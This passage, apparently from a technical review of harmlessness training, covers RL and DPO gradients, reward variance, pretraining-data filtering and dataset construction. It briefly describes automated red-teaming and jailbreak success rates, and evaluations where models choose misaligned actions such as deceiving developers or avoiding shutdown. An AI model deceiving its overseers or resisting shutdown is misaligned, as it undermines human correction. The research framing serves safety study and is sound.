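A policy that complies with 99% of harmful requests has almost no refusals for reinforcement learning to reward. Its gradient factor is 0.0099, the same as for a policy that complies with 1%, but it has far more harmful behaviour to unlearn. Following the exact gradient, it would take more than four times as long to go from 99% compliance to 50% as from 50% to 5%.

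Supervised training doesn't have this problem, because it supplies the harmless response and the policy doesn't have to sample one. The loss on a safe demonstration is $-\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of harm is $p$, the harmful rate. When that rate is 99%, the gradient is 0.99, which is 100 times the reinforcement-learning gradient for a score gap of 1. Once the policy mostly refuses, the supervised gradient becomes small as well.

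The 2023 experiments by Razin and colleagues support doing supervised training first. They used PPO to train two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of these, the pretrained model's responses to many prompts all earned about the same low reward. On NarrativeQA, for example, the model often continued the passage instead of answering the question about it. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average reward of 0.10 on the NarrativeQA training data, compared with 0.54 when supervised training came first. Raising the learning rate or sampling more randomly during reinforcement learning did not improve on the default settings.

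The supervised stage could also be short. After a supervised stage that used 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual training steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised stage.

To check whether reinforcement learning had stalled only because the policy never sampled a good response, the researchers also ran classification experiments with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still stalled on inputs where every likely output scored equally badly, while supervised training quickly solved them. None of these experiments involved harm, but when a model answers every harmful request, its likely responses to those requests also all score equally badly.

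For harmlessness training, this suggests giving such a model enough safe demonstrations that it sometimes refuses, but not so many that it always does. The few hundred that Bianchi and colleagues mixed into their instruction data may already be more than necessary.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy isn't enough because it ignores how far apart the scores are. They prove that the time a policy needs for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the *reward variance* raised to the power $-1/3$. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting this variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time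 ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

To test this, the researchers trained five reward models for one policy, an instruction-following version of Pythia-2.8B. The preference data came from the policy's own responses, from UltraFeedback or from a mixture of the two. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They also made a reward model that ranked all responses correctly but gave them very similar scores.

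| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training a reward model only on other models' responses made it better at judging those responses but worse at judging the policy's own, and roughly halved the reward variance. The reward model that ranked responses perfectly improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Accuracy still mattered, because a policy trained long enough with an imperfect reward model could start to get worse by the true standard.

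The same researchers prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can make another improve very slowly. The proof uses two policies that almost never produce each other's good responses. A reward model that singles out a response only the first policy produces will score nearly all of the second policy's responses alike. The most effective reward model also varied by policy in experiments with four public reward models and policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families.

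These experiments used general preference data, but the consequences for harmlessness are easy to work out. Suppose harmful responses score 2 points lower than harmless ones, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5 because of tone and length. The total variance for a prompt is then:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = 4p(1-p) + 0.25$$

Under the same reward model, whether a response is harmful accounts for 80% of the variance in reward when the starting model's harmful rate is 50%, but about 14% when the rate is 1%. For the model with the 1% rate, differences in reward mostly reflect differences between refusals, so reinforcement learning would mainly teach it to give the kinds of refusals that score higher.

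### Training directly on another model's responses

DPO never samples from the policy, so rare harm doesn't slow it down in the same way. In the two-outcome case, the first DPO step on a mixed pair has a gradient of $\beta/2$ with respect to the log-odds of harm, whether $p$ is 1% or 50%. Mixed pairs from another model might therefore seem ideal for a policy that seldom misbehaves.

A real policy has many possible responses, and a preference pair compares only two of them. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a small example. A reference model chooses between two responses with equal probability and never gives a third. The data contain one comparison, which favours the first response over the second. DPO can minimise its loss by giving the first response a probability of 10%, the second 0% and the third 90%, since the loss depends only on the first two.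 If the first response is a refusal and the other two are different recipes for a bomb, the trained policy avoids one recipe but writes the other 90% of the time. PPO can't produce this policy, because its KL penalty rules out responses that the reference model never gives.

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on SafeRLHF, the dataset from Dai and colleagues' project. They started from Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned on the Alpaca data. They used helpfulness labels for pairs in which both responses were safe and safety labels for the rest. Models from Dai and colleagues' project scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, the model that project released. Each row from the third to the fifth adds one change to the row above.

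| Training | Safe responses | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Supervised training on safe responses first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Unsafe-unsafe pairs also removed | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Safe-safe pairs also removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the policy's own responses, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on the policy's own responses, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
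| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

With the same starting model and preference dataset, PPO raised the share of safe responses to 99.5% and plain DPO only to 55.4%. The labels evidently contained enough information about harm for a reward model to guide the policy to safe behaviour, but DPO failed to get that information into the policy. The starting model gave harmful responses 58.4% of the time, close to the rate at which reinforcement learning works fastest, so PPO's advantage might be much smaller with a model that rarely misbehaves.

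Xu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the starting model's responses and those in the dataset. Supervised training on the dataset's safe responses improved the result, but it also taught the model to respond safely, so the gain may not come from a closer match alone. The mismatch may not have been large, because Dai and colleagues collected the responses from Alpaca-7B and models they trained from it.

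Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe helped even more. Dropping the unsafe-unsafe pairs raised the safe share by 9 points, and then dropping the safe-safe pairs raised it by another 15. But the second step also lowered the helpfulness score by more than 5 points, because the safe-safe pairs had helpfulness labels.

The rounds of DPO on the model's own responses started from the supervised stage and used pairs labelled by a reward model. One round did better than DPO on all the original pairs but worse than DPO on only the mixed ones. A second round reached 99.7%, overtaking DPO on the mixed pairs. For this model, at least, filtering the original pairs helped more than a single round of training on its own responses.

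### When a policy's own pairs make it less safe

Training a model on pairs of its own responses can make it refuse fewer harmful requests if it already refuses most of them. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses, with the aim of making it refuse unsafe prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

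This can happen because DPO only has to widen the gap between the two responses in a pair, and it can do so by lowering the probability of both, as long as the rejected one falls further. The researchers call this drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. In a very small example, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and some of the lost probability went to "Yes".

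Similar responses are the most dangerous. When the model represents two refusals in nearly the same way internally, an update against one also pushes down the other, and the probability has to go somewhere. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with a score they call CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. The score depends on the model's own representations, so a pair that is safe for one model may be risky for another.

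Kumar and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, but on mixed pairs that other models had written. After training, its harmful rate on SORRY-Bench was 6.7%. The two experiments used different prompts and measures, so they don't isolate the effect of the pairs. Still, they give little support to the claim that a policy's own responses are always better training data.

Recent comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data mostly measure the general quality of answers, and their results conflict. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on either each model's own responses or those in UltraFeedback, then measured how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose 9.5 points with its own responses and 3.1 with UltraFeedback's. Zephyr, which had less prior training on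 preferences, gained 5.6 points with its own and 12.7 with UltraFeedback's. Phi-2 got slightly worse with its own responses and barely improved with UltraFeedback's.

After one round on UltraFeedback, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from a second round of the same outside data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, which other models can supply, and later needs high-quality ones closer to its own best output. A similar order may suit harmlessness, since a model that can't yet refuse properly won't write good refusals to learn from. The last stage would differ, though, because the model supplies fewer harmful responses for comparison as it gets better at refusing.

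*CroCo*, a 2026 study of multilingual training, found that pairs from a smaller model improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, much less than pairs from EuroLLM-9B itself. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) suggests that on-policy data, which come from the model being trained, help mostly with questions that have a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference to open-ended writing. Refusing a harmful request resembles both kinds of task, since a response can be clearly wrong but there are many good ways to decline. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that combining a model's own responses with those from other sources worked better than using either alone, partly because a small model's own responses are often poor.

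### Ordering pairs by the starting model's own answers

If a pair's effect depends on the model, a developer might use the model to decide when to train on it. Kumar and colleagues do this with a *preference alignment margin*. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once. A separate, small language model turns that answer, the safe response and the unsafe response into vectors that represent their meaning. The margin is:

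$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{-})$$

Here $e_{\hat y}$, $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the vectors for the model's own answer, the safe response and the unsafe response. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose the model answers the wifi question by recommending an app, and its answer has a similarity of 0.5 to the safe response, which is a refusal, and 0.8 to the unsafe response. The margin is −0.3, so the pair counts as hard. If the model had refused, the margin would probably be positive and the pair would count as easy.

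The training method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs from easy to hard and splits them into three equal groups. The model trains on one group at a time, and at the end of each stage it becomes the new reference model. Within a stage, the method also brings in harder pairs gradually. After a share $t/T$ of the training steps, the model can draw on this share of the group, starting from the easiest:

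$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

With the researchers' $c_0$ of 0.01, half of the group is available after a quarter of the steps and about 71% after half of the steps.

The table compares this method with ordinary DPO and three partial versions. The harmful rates are averages, calculated from the published results, over three models without guardrails and three sets of requests from outside the training data.

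| Method | Order of pairs | New reference model at each stage | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Random | No | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | No | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Easy to hard between stages, random within them | Yes | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Gradually growing pool | No | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Gradually growing pool within each stage | Yes | 9.9% |

Besides the 13.6-point fall in the harmful rate, the full method cut the average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. In single runs with Qwen3, the gain over ordinary DPO grew with the size of the starting model, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion.

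The ordering clearly matters, but the growing pool also makes the model see easy pairs more often, because they are available from the start and hard pairs only near the end. Updating the reference model also loosens the KL penalty, since each stage measures drift from a model that has already changed. In the two-outcome formula with $D/\beta = 3$, three full stages would take a harmful rate of 99% to 83%, then 20%, then 1.2%. Curri-DPO also updates the reference model but performed far worse, so a looser penalty can't explain the whole gain.

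On the original releases, with their safety training intact, the same method could lower the harmful rate only slightly. Across the same nine combinations of model and test, the rate averaged about 2.1% after ordinary DPO and about 1.3% after Staged-Competence. Each figure comes from single runs, and five of the nine rates were already at or near zero with ordinary DPO. This fits the prediction that a low starting rate shrinks the visible gain.

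The experiments support only limited conclusions about the margin. Kumar and colleagues calculated it separately for each model, but they didn't test whether one model's ordering would work just as well for another. Some prompts might be easy for every model. The models without guardrails gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the test requests, so most of the differences in margin may reflect topic or wording rather than whether the model refused.

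The experiments also don't show which pairs a developer should keep. In single runs on two models, Staged-Competence with 75% of the data did better than ordinary DPO with all of it. With 50%, it did better on LLaMA-3-8B but worse on Qwen3-8B. The researchers chose these subsets at random from each difficulty group, so both contained easy and hard pairs in the original proportions. To test whether a pair's value depends on the model, researchers would have to train several models on only the easy or only the hard pairs, using each model's own difficulty rankings and the other models'.

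## Whether pretraining should remove harmful behaviour

Developers partly determine a starting model's harmful rate when they choose its pretraining text. If they filter out insults, threats and advice on crime, the model has fewer examples to imitate, and $p$ should be lower before preference training starts. But the model also has fewer examples from which to learn what harm looks like. A lower $p$ also means a weaker training signal against harm, because few of the model's own responses are harmful and the gradient from them is small.

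Whether the trade is worth making depends on what the filter removes. *Knowledge of harm* is the ability to recognise it, for example to tell a phishing email from a genuine bank email. *Disposition to harm*, which $p$ measures, is how readily a model produces it, for example by writing a phishing email when asked. Dangerous technical knowledge, such as a working method for making a nerve agent, differs from both, since a model can have it and still refuse every request to share it.

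### Toxicity filters

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data tends to weaken both a model's knowledge of such text and its disposition to produce it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of C4, a large collection of web text. They scored each document with the Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning profane, explicit, insulting or threatening. They then removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold, the strictest of which removed 39% of the data.

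The models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, but they were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even after further training on labelled examples. The models that identified it best were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. On question answering unrelated to toxicity, the strictest filter lowered scores by 2.7% on average, and the opposite filter raised them by 1.7%. Having less training data may explain some of the loss, but scores rose with the opposite filter even though it also removed data.

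This may be partly because toxic text isn't always low-quality text. Longpre and colleagues found that books had more profanity and sexual content than most sources, but also higher quality scores. When they removed books from the Pile, about 7% of the data, toxic output fell by 6.2% and toxicity identification by only 1.3%. That could be a worthwhile trade-off for a developer who plans to release a model straight after pretraining, but these experiments don't cover what happens when safety training follows.

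### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model that starts out more toxic can end up less toxic. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from the online forum 4chan, which they treated as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

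The researchers expected this to work because of how networks store concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. If it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and a concept that is rare in the training data may overlap heavily with a common one. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then damage something unrelated. Li and colleagues call this overlap *entanglement* and measure it as:

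$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept $i$. The measure is 0 if that direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. The researchers first trained a tiny network with four dimensions on 12 artificial sequences, so at least two directions had to overlap by 0.43 or more. The sequences they made rare were more entangled than the rest, which averaged about 0.8. The gap closed as they added more examples of the rare sequences.

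To look for a similar effect in Olmo-1B, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect toxic text from a model's activations. They trained one probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. On average, the probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the model trained with none (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). The gain was small, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more heads on which the probes did especially well.

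Li and colleagues used those heads for *activation steering*, which changes a model's activations while it generates text. They chose the 30 best heads and shifted their activations away from toxicity, at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output, supervised training on general instructions, and DPO on UltraFeedback.

The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained on 10%. The scores, which range from 0 to 100, are the Perspective API's ratings of responses to 3,000 prompts from each of two public sets. Toxigen's toxic prompts target demographic groups such as ethnic minorities, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished texts that tend to draw out toxic continuations.

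| Intervention | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised training | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
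| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both sets before any intervention, but less toxic after every intervention. The difference after supervised training was small and, with two training runs per version, may be due to chance. The difference after DPO was large. DPO lowered the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts by 1.5 points and the other model's by 33.

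The model that started out worse finished better, and its higher starting rate can't fully explain this, although it gave training more to remove. If training divided every model's odds of harm by the same number, as in the two-outcome formula for the KL penalty, the model that started out worse would also have finished worse. The preference data can't explain the reversal either, because both models trained on the same pairs, which were about general answer quality and not toxicity. Something about the model itself must have made the same training more effective, and a clearer internal representation of toxicity is a plausible candidate.

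Li and colleagues found that steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss on this text from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability it typically gave the correct next token fell by almost half. Its score of 2.6 on Toxigen therefore comes from a badly impaired model. A fairer comparison is between the 10% model under weak steering and the clean model under strong steering. The 10% model then had a much lower loss (2.65 against 2.88) and was less toxic on Toxigen (16.3 against 19.8). On RealToxicityPrompts it was more toxic than the strongly steered clean model, but about as toxic as the clean model under medium steering, which had a loss of 2.72.

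Steering worked best when 4chan text made up about 10% of the pretraining data. With DPO, 10% was best on RealToxicityPrompts, and 15% was slightly better on Toxigen. Toxicity rose again at higher shares, though at 20% it was still well below the clean model's after DPO. The researchers compared probes only at 0% and 25%, so the probe results don't explain why toxicity starts to rise again as more toxic text is added.

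Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% of those to the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With only 200 requests, the gap between the two steered models could be due to chance.

These models are very small and had little training by current standards, and the best share could be quite different in a larger one. The researchers recommend finding it by experiment. Toxicity is also a narrow kind of harm, and 4chan posts probably teach a model more about abuse than about fraud. The experiment is strong evidence that cleaner pretraining data doesn't always give a safer final model, but it doesn't establish that developers should add toxic posts to their data.

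### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful subjects in the pretraining data but change how the text treats them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this for models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used classifiers to score web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, then used a language model to rewrite those with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the dangers or history of what they described. In one case, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

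For documents with scores of 4 or 5, the researchers generated dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, they inserted a marker at random points in unsafe text, so that the model would learn to predict the marker wherever text was becoming harmful. During generation, a procedure called Safe Beam Search compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

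After pretraining, each model went through instruction tuning that included safety examples. All the models then had low attack success rates, another floor effect, so a developer who tested them at that stage might have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference. The difference appeared after the researchers trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after that step.

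| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Full method, with markers and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model slightly worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The full method's 8.4% rate comes from both better pretraining text and a change in how the model generates its answers. The new text alone lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. Using the markers only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%, so the model evidently has to learn them earlier.

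The method also made models safer before any instruction tuning. The ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Li and colleagues made the opposite choice, accepting a more toxic base model because it was easier to correct.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers supports the finding about safe-only data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then added the rewritten text and refusals. With ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe, and those given the added material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. With Safe Beam Search, adding the material from the beginning worked better, probably because the model had longer to learn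 what the markers meant.

The two projects share data, methods and model size, so the second isn't an independent replication. Models that started on the new material earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of material, which suggests that timing matters too.

### Examples of good behaviour

Filtering helps in some cases. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied text about AI systems, such as science fiction about murderous robots and research papers on deceptive models. They suspected that a model trained on many such descriptions will behave like the AIs in them when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. To test this, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary data, and another left out most documents about AI, about 9% of the total. Two more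 versions added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either a good or a bad action.

Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The next table shows how often models chose the misaligned action on questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents. Post-training consisted of supervised training followed by DPO, and the post-trained models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

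| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| AI documents removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| AI documents removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 20.9% |

Adding good examples helped far more than filtering, and doing both was only slightly better than adding good examples alone. Good examples also lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions with no matching synthetic documents, so the model wasn't just repeating answers from those documents.

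The last row resembles Li and colleagues' result. Adding bad examples throughout pretraining made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it chose misaligned actions less often than either the ordinary or the filtered model. Timing mattered here too. When the researchers added bad examples only in the last tenth or so of base-model training, the model chose misaligned actions 42.3% of the time after post-training, more often than with ordinary data. Each version comes from a single training run, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the difference, so these results support Li and colleagues less strongly than they appear to.

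The ordinary base model's 44.7% is close to the 50% that guessing would give, so it may show little more than a weak model struggling with the questions. The 9.2% is much harder to explain that way. But choosing the better of two written options is a different task from refusing a request for malware, so the test doesn't measure $p$.

That difference may also explain why filtering helped here but not in Maini and colleagues' experiment. Tice and colleagues removed descriptions of the character the model plays in their test, so the model was trained on fewer bad examples of how an AI behaves. Maini and colleagues removed whole subjects, and a model trained on nothing about fraud may fail to recognize a fraudulent request.

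### Knowing about harm without producing it

Filtering alone reduced toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' experiments and misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues'. But Li, Maini and Tice and their colleagues each got their best final results from models pretrained partly on material about harm. Li and colleagues added raw toxic text and relied on later interventions to suppress it, whereas Maini and colleagues, and Tice and colleagues, added text in which somebody explains the harm or chooses not to cause it, so the base model was already less likely to misbehave. None of the experiments compares the two approaches on the same model.

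Li and colleagues' steering experiment is the clearest evidence that a model can lose a harmful disposition and keep the related knowledge. Steering changes activations during generation but not the model's weights, so what the model has learned about toxicity remains. With medium steering, the 10% model's score on Toxigen fell from 49.5 to 8.2. The method needs the model's knowledge of toxicity, because without a good representation of it there would be no direction to steer away from.

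Changes to pretraining can also teach a model more about harm while making it produce less of it. Sam and colleagues trained linear probes to tell safe web text from unsafe. The probes did better when the rewritten text and refusals had been introduced earlier, especially with the markers. Models trained with this material were also safer than models trained only on safe text. However, the models that separated safe and unsafe text most clearly internally weren't the safest under ordinary sampling, so a model can represent the difference without acting on it.

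Keeping the knowledge is risky if the disposition can come back. Further training on school mathematics undid much of the safety of Maini and colleagues' ordinary model. Tice and colleagues' models held up better, keeping roughly their post-training misalignment rates after more than 700 million further tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. But when the researchers trained them on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice, every version became broadly misaligned, including the one with good examples in its pretraining.

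For preference training, a starting model that rarely produces harmful responses is less of a worry than one that poorly distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones. If a model rarely misbehaves, its developer can take harmful responses from another model and pair them with harmless ones. But if the model represents a scam and an honest offer in nearly the same way, better pairs may not help much, because an update against one would also affect the other.

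### Dangerous technical knowledge

Filtering out technical instructions for weapons, unlike filtering out abuse, is meant to limit what somebody could get from the model after defeating its refusals. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can remove their safety training by training them further. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which rigorous filtering left models with very little knowledge of the technical topics it targeted. They also suggest removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when it is being monitored.

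Such a filter might not lower the harmful rate at all. A model that has never read about nerve agent synthesis may still agree to explain it and invent the steps. Its answer would be less dangerous, but the filter would not have made the model more likely to refuse, so $p$ would stay the same under the rule that Wan and colleagues' annotator used for weapons.

Keeping instructions for making weapons out of pretraining data doesn't require removing everything about weapons. A model can learn from news reports and history books that nerve agents kill people and that a request to make one is alarming, without reading a synthesis route. The rewriting method of Maini and colleagues wouldn't reliably remove such a route, because it is designed to preserve a document's facts while changing how they are presented. A developer worried about weapons would have to find and remove the dangerous details,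 but could leave the rest of the discussion in.

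## Building a dataset in which harmful behaviour appears

If a model seldom misbehaves, ordinary questions will produce few pairs of one harmful and one harmless response. Developers can get more harmful responses by using harder prompts, sampling more responses per prompt, using a model with less safety training, or writing the responses by hand. The choice affects what the dataset teaches, because a harmful response can differ from a harmless one in many ways besides the harm.

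### Getting more harm from the same model

Harder prompts can greatly raise the rate of harmful responses. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) sampled 80,000 sentences without prompts from GPT-2-xl, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. A classifier rated fewer than 1% of them toxic. The researchers then trained another model to write prompts that would draw out toxic text, and the share rose to 31% on average. If every prompt had the same harmful rate, this would raise the share of mixed pairs (one harmful response and one harmless) from under 2% to about 43%.

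Automated searches tend to find one weakness and repeat it, as with the questions about being invisible that worked on the Gopher chatbot. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues also rewarded the prompt generator for varying the prompts within a batch. Without that reward, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you" and elicited no toxic text. Even with it, the prompts clustered around a few subjects, such as women, homosexuality and the police, so a developer who needs examples of fraud would have to direct the search towards it.

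People can follow up on whatever a model gets wrong, but they cost more. *Safer-Instruct* cites a cost of at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's red-teaming data, which has about 40,000 conversations. Continuing each conversation from the more harmful response, as Anthropic did for HH-RLHF, produces more harmful behaviour per worker but leaves few examples of an assistant staying harmless when the user persists.

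If all the unusually worded prompts in a dataset are harmful, a model can learn to refuse unusually worded prompts even when they are harmless. Adding harmless requests with the same kind of wording should help.

Drawing more samples per prompt can turn up harmful responses while keeping the prompts ordinary. If 1% of responses are harmful, it takes 100 samples on average to find one, and if 0.1% are, it takes 1,000. A judge has to check every sample. Dai and colleagues sampled at four temperatures, from 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, to 1.2, where the model picks unlikely tokens much more often. Higher temperatures can bring out answers that a model would rarely give otherwise, but they also produce more garbled text.

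### Harmful responses from other models and from people

Harmful responses are easy to get from a model without safety training, which is one reason the Alpaca models were useful for BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. But such a model is often weaker in other ways too. If its harmful answers are clumsy and the refusals come from a better writer, a model trained on the pairs also learns to tell bad writing from good. Malware written by a small model may not run, so the dataset might not include examples of the harm that a more capable model could do.

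*Safer-Instruct* takes its rejected responses from text that people wrote, because safety filters make it hard to generate harmful responses with models like GPT-4. The researchers collected posts from Reddit, Twitter and a hate-speech dataset. They trained a LLaMA model to write a request that could have produced a given response, and kept the requests that GPT-4 judged unsafe to answer. GPT-4 then wrote the preferred responses and checked them.

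About 22,200 posts yielded 10,254 pairs. The filters kept 65% of the hate speech but only 28% of the self-harm posts, perhaps because many self-harm posts came from people describing their own distress. One of the researchers read 200 of the pairs and found 99% of the preferred responses appropriate, though many were the same stock refusal. A more basic problem is that a chatbot would rarely answer a request with something that reads like a forum post, so training a policy to avoid such text may do little to change the harmful answers it would give.

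A dataset full of harmful responses is itself a risk. Dai and colleagues warn that somebody could train a model on their public data with the objectives reversed. In a set of mixed pairs, that only requires swapping the labels. Rejected responses about weapons might also contain working instructions, so a developer would have to keep them secure or leave out the dangerous details.

Developers can filter for mixed pairs after using any of these methods. At a harmful rate of 1%, the judge from the earlier example would mark about 371 of 10,000 pairs as mixed, and people could read just those and discard the ones it marked wrongly. This is much less work than reading every pair, but the developer still has to generate 10,000 pairs to get about 177 that are actually mixed. The filter also keeps only the harm that the judge detects. If the judge has no category for misinformation, the dataset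 will contain little of it, and testing the trained model with the same judge won't reveal the gap.

### Collecting data in rounds

As a model becomes safer, it produces fewer of the harmful responses needed to train it further. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new data in each of three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, they sampled responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy with reinforcement learning. The next round started from the resulting policy.

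The prompts for the first round came mainly from public safety datasets. The model learned to handle most of these, so from the second round the researchers attacked it and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Each time, they also adjusted the proportions of prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model already handled, safety prompts it still failed and new red-teaming prompts. Some of the attacks produced answers that refused a request but gave harmful information anyway. These are useful as rejected responses, because a reward model that scored answers only on whether they refused would rate them too highly.

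Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The cost scores suggest that most of the fall came in the first two rounds. The first clearly shifted responses towards the safe side, and the second further reduced the number of harmful ones. The third mainly made responses more helpful while keeping most of them safe. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so easy prompts alone don't explain the low final rate.

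If 53.08% of responses were harmful, up to 49.8% of pairs would be mixed, with one harmful and one harmless response. At 2.45%, the limit is 4.8%. A fourth round on prompts like these would therefore need about ten times as many labels for each mixed pair, unless red teaming found prompts that the model still failed.

The separate reward and cost models let the researchers change the emphasis on safety during training. The reward model learns from the helpfulness labels and the cost model from the harmlessness labels. Training then solves:

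$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

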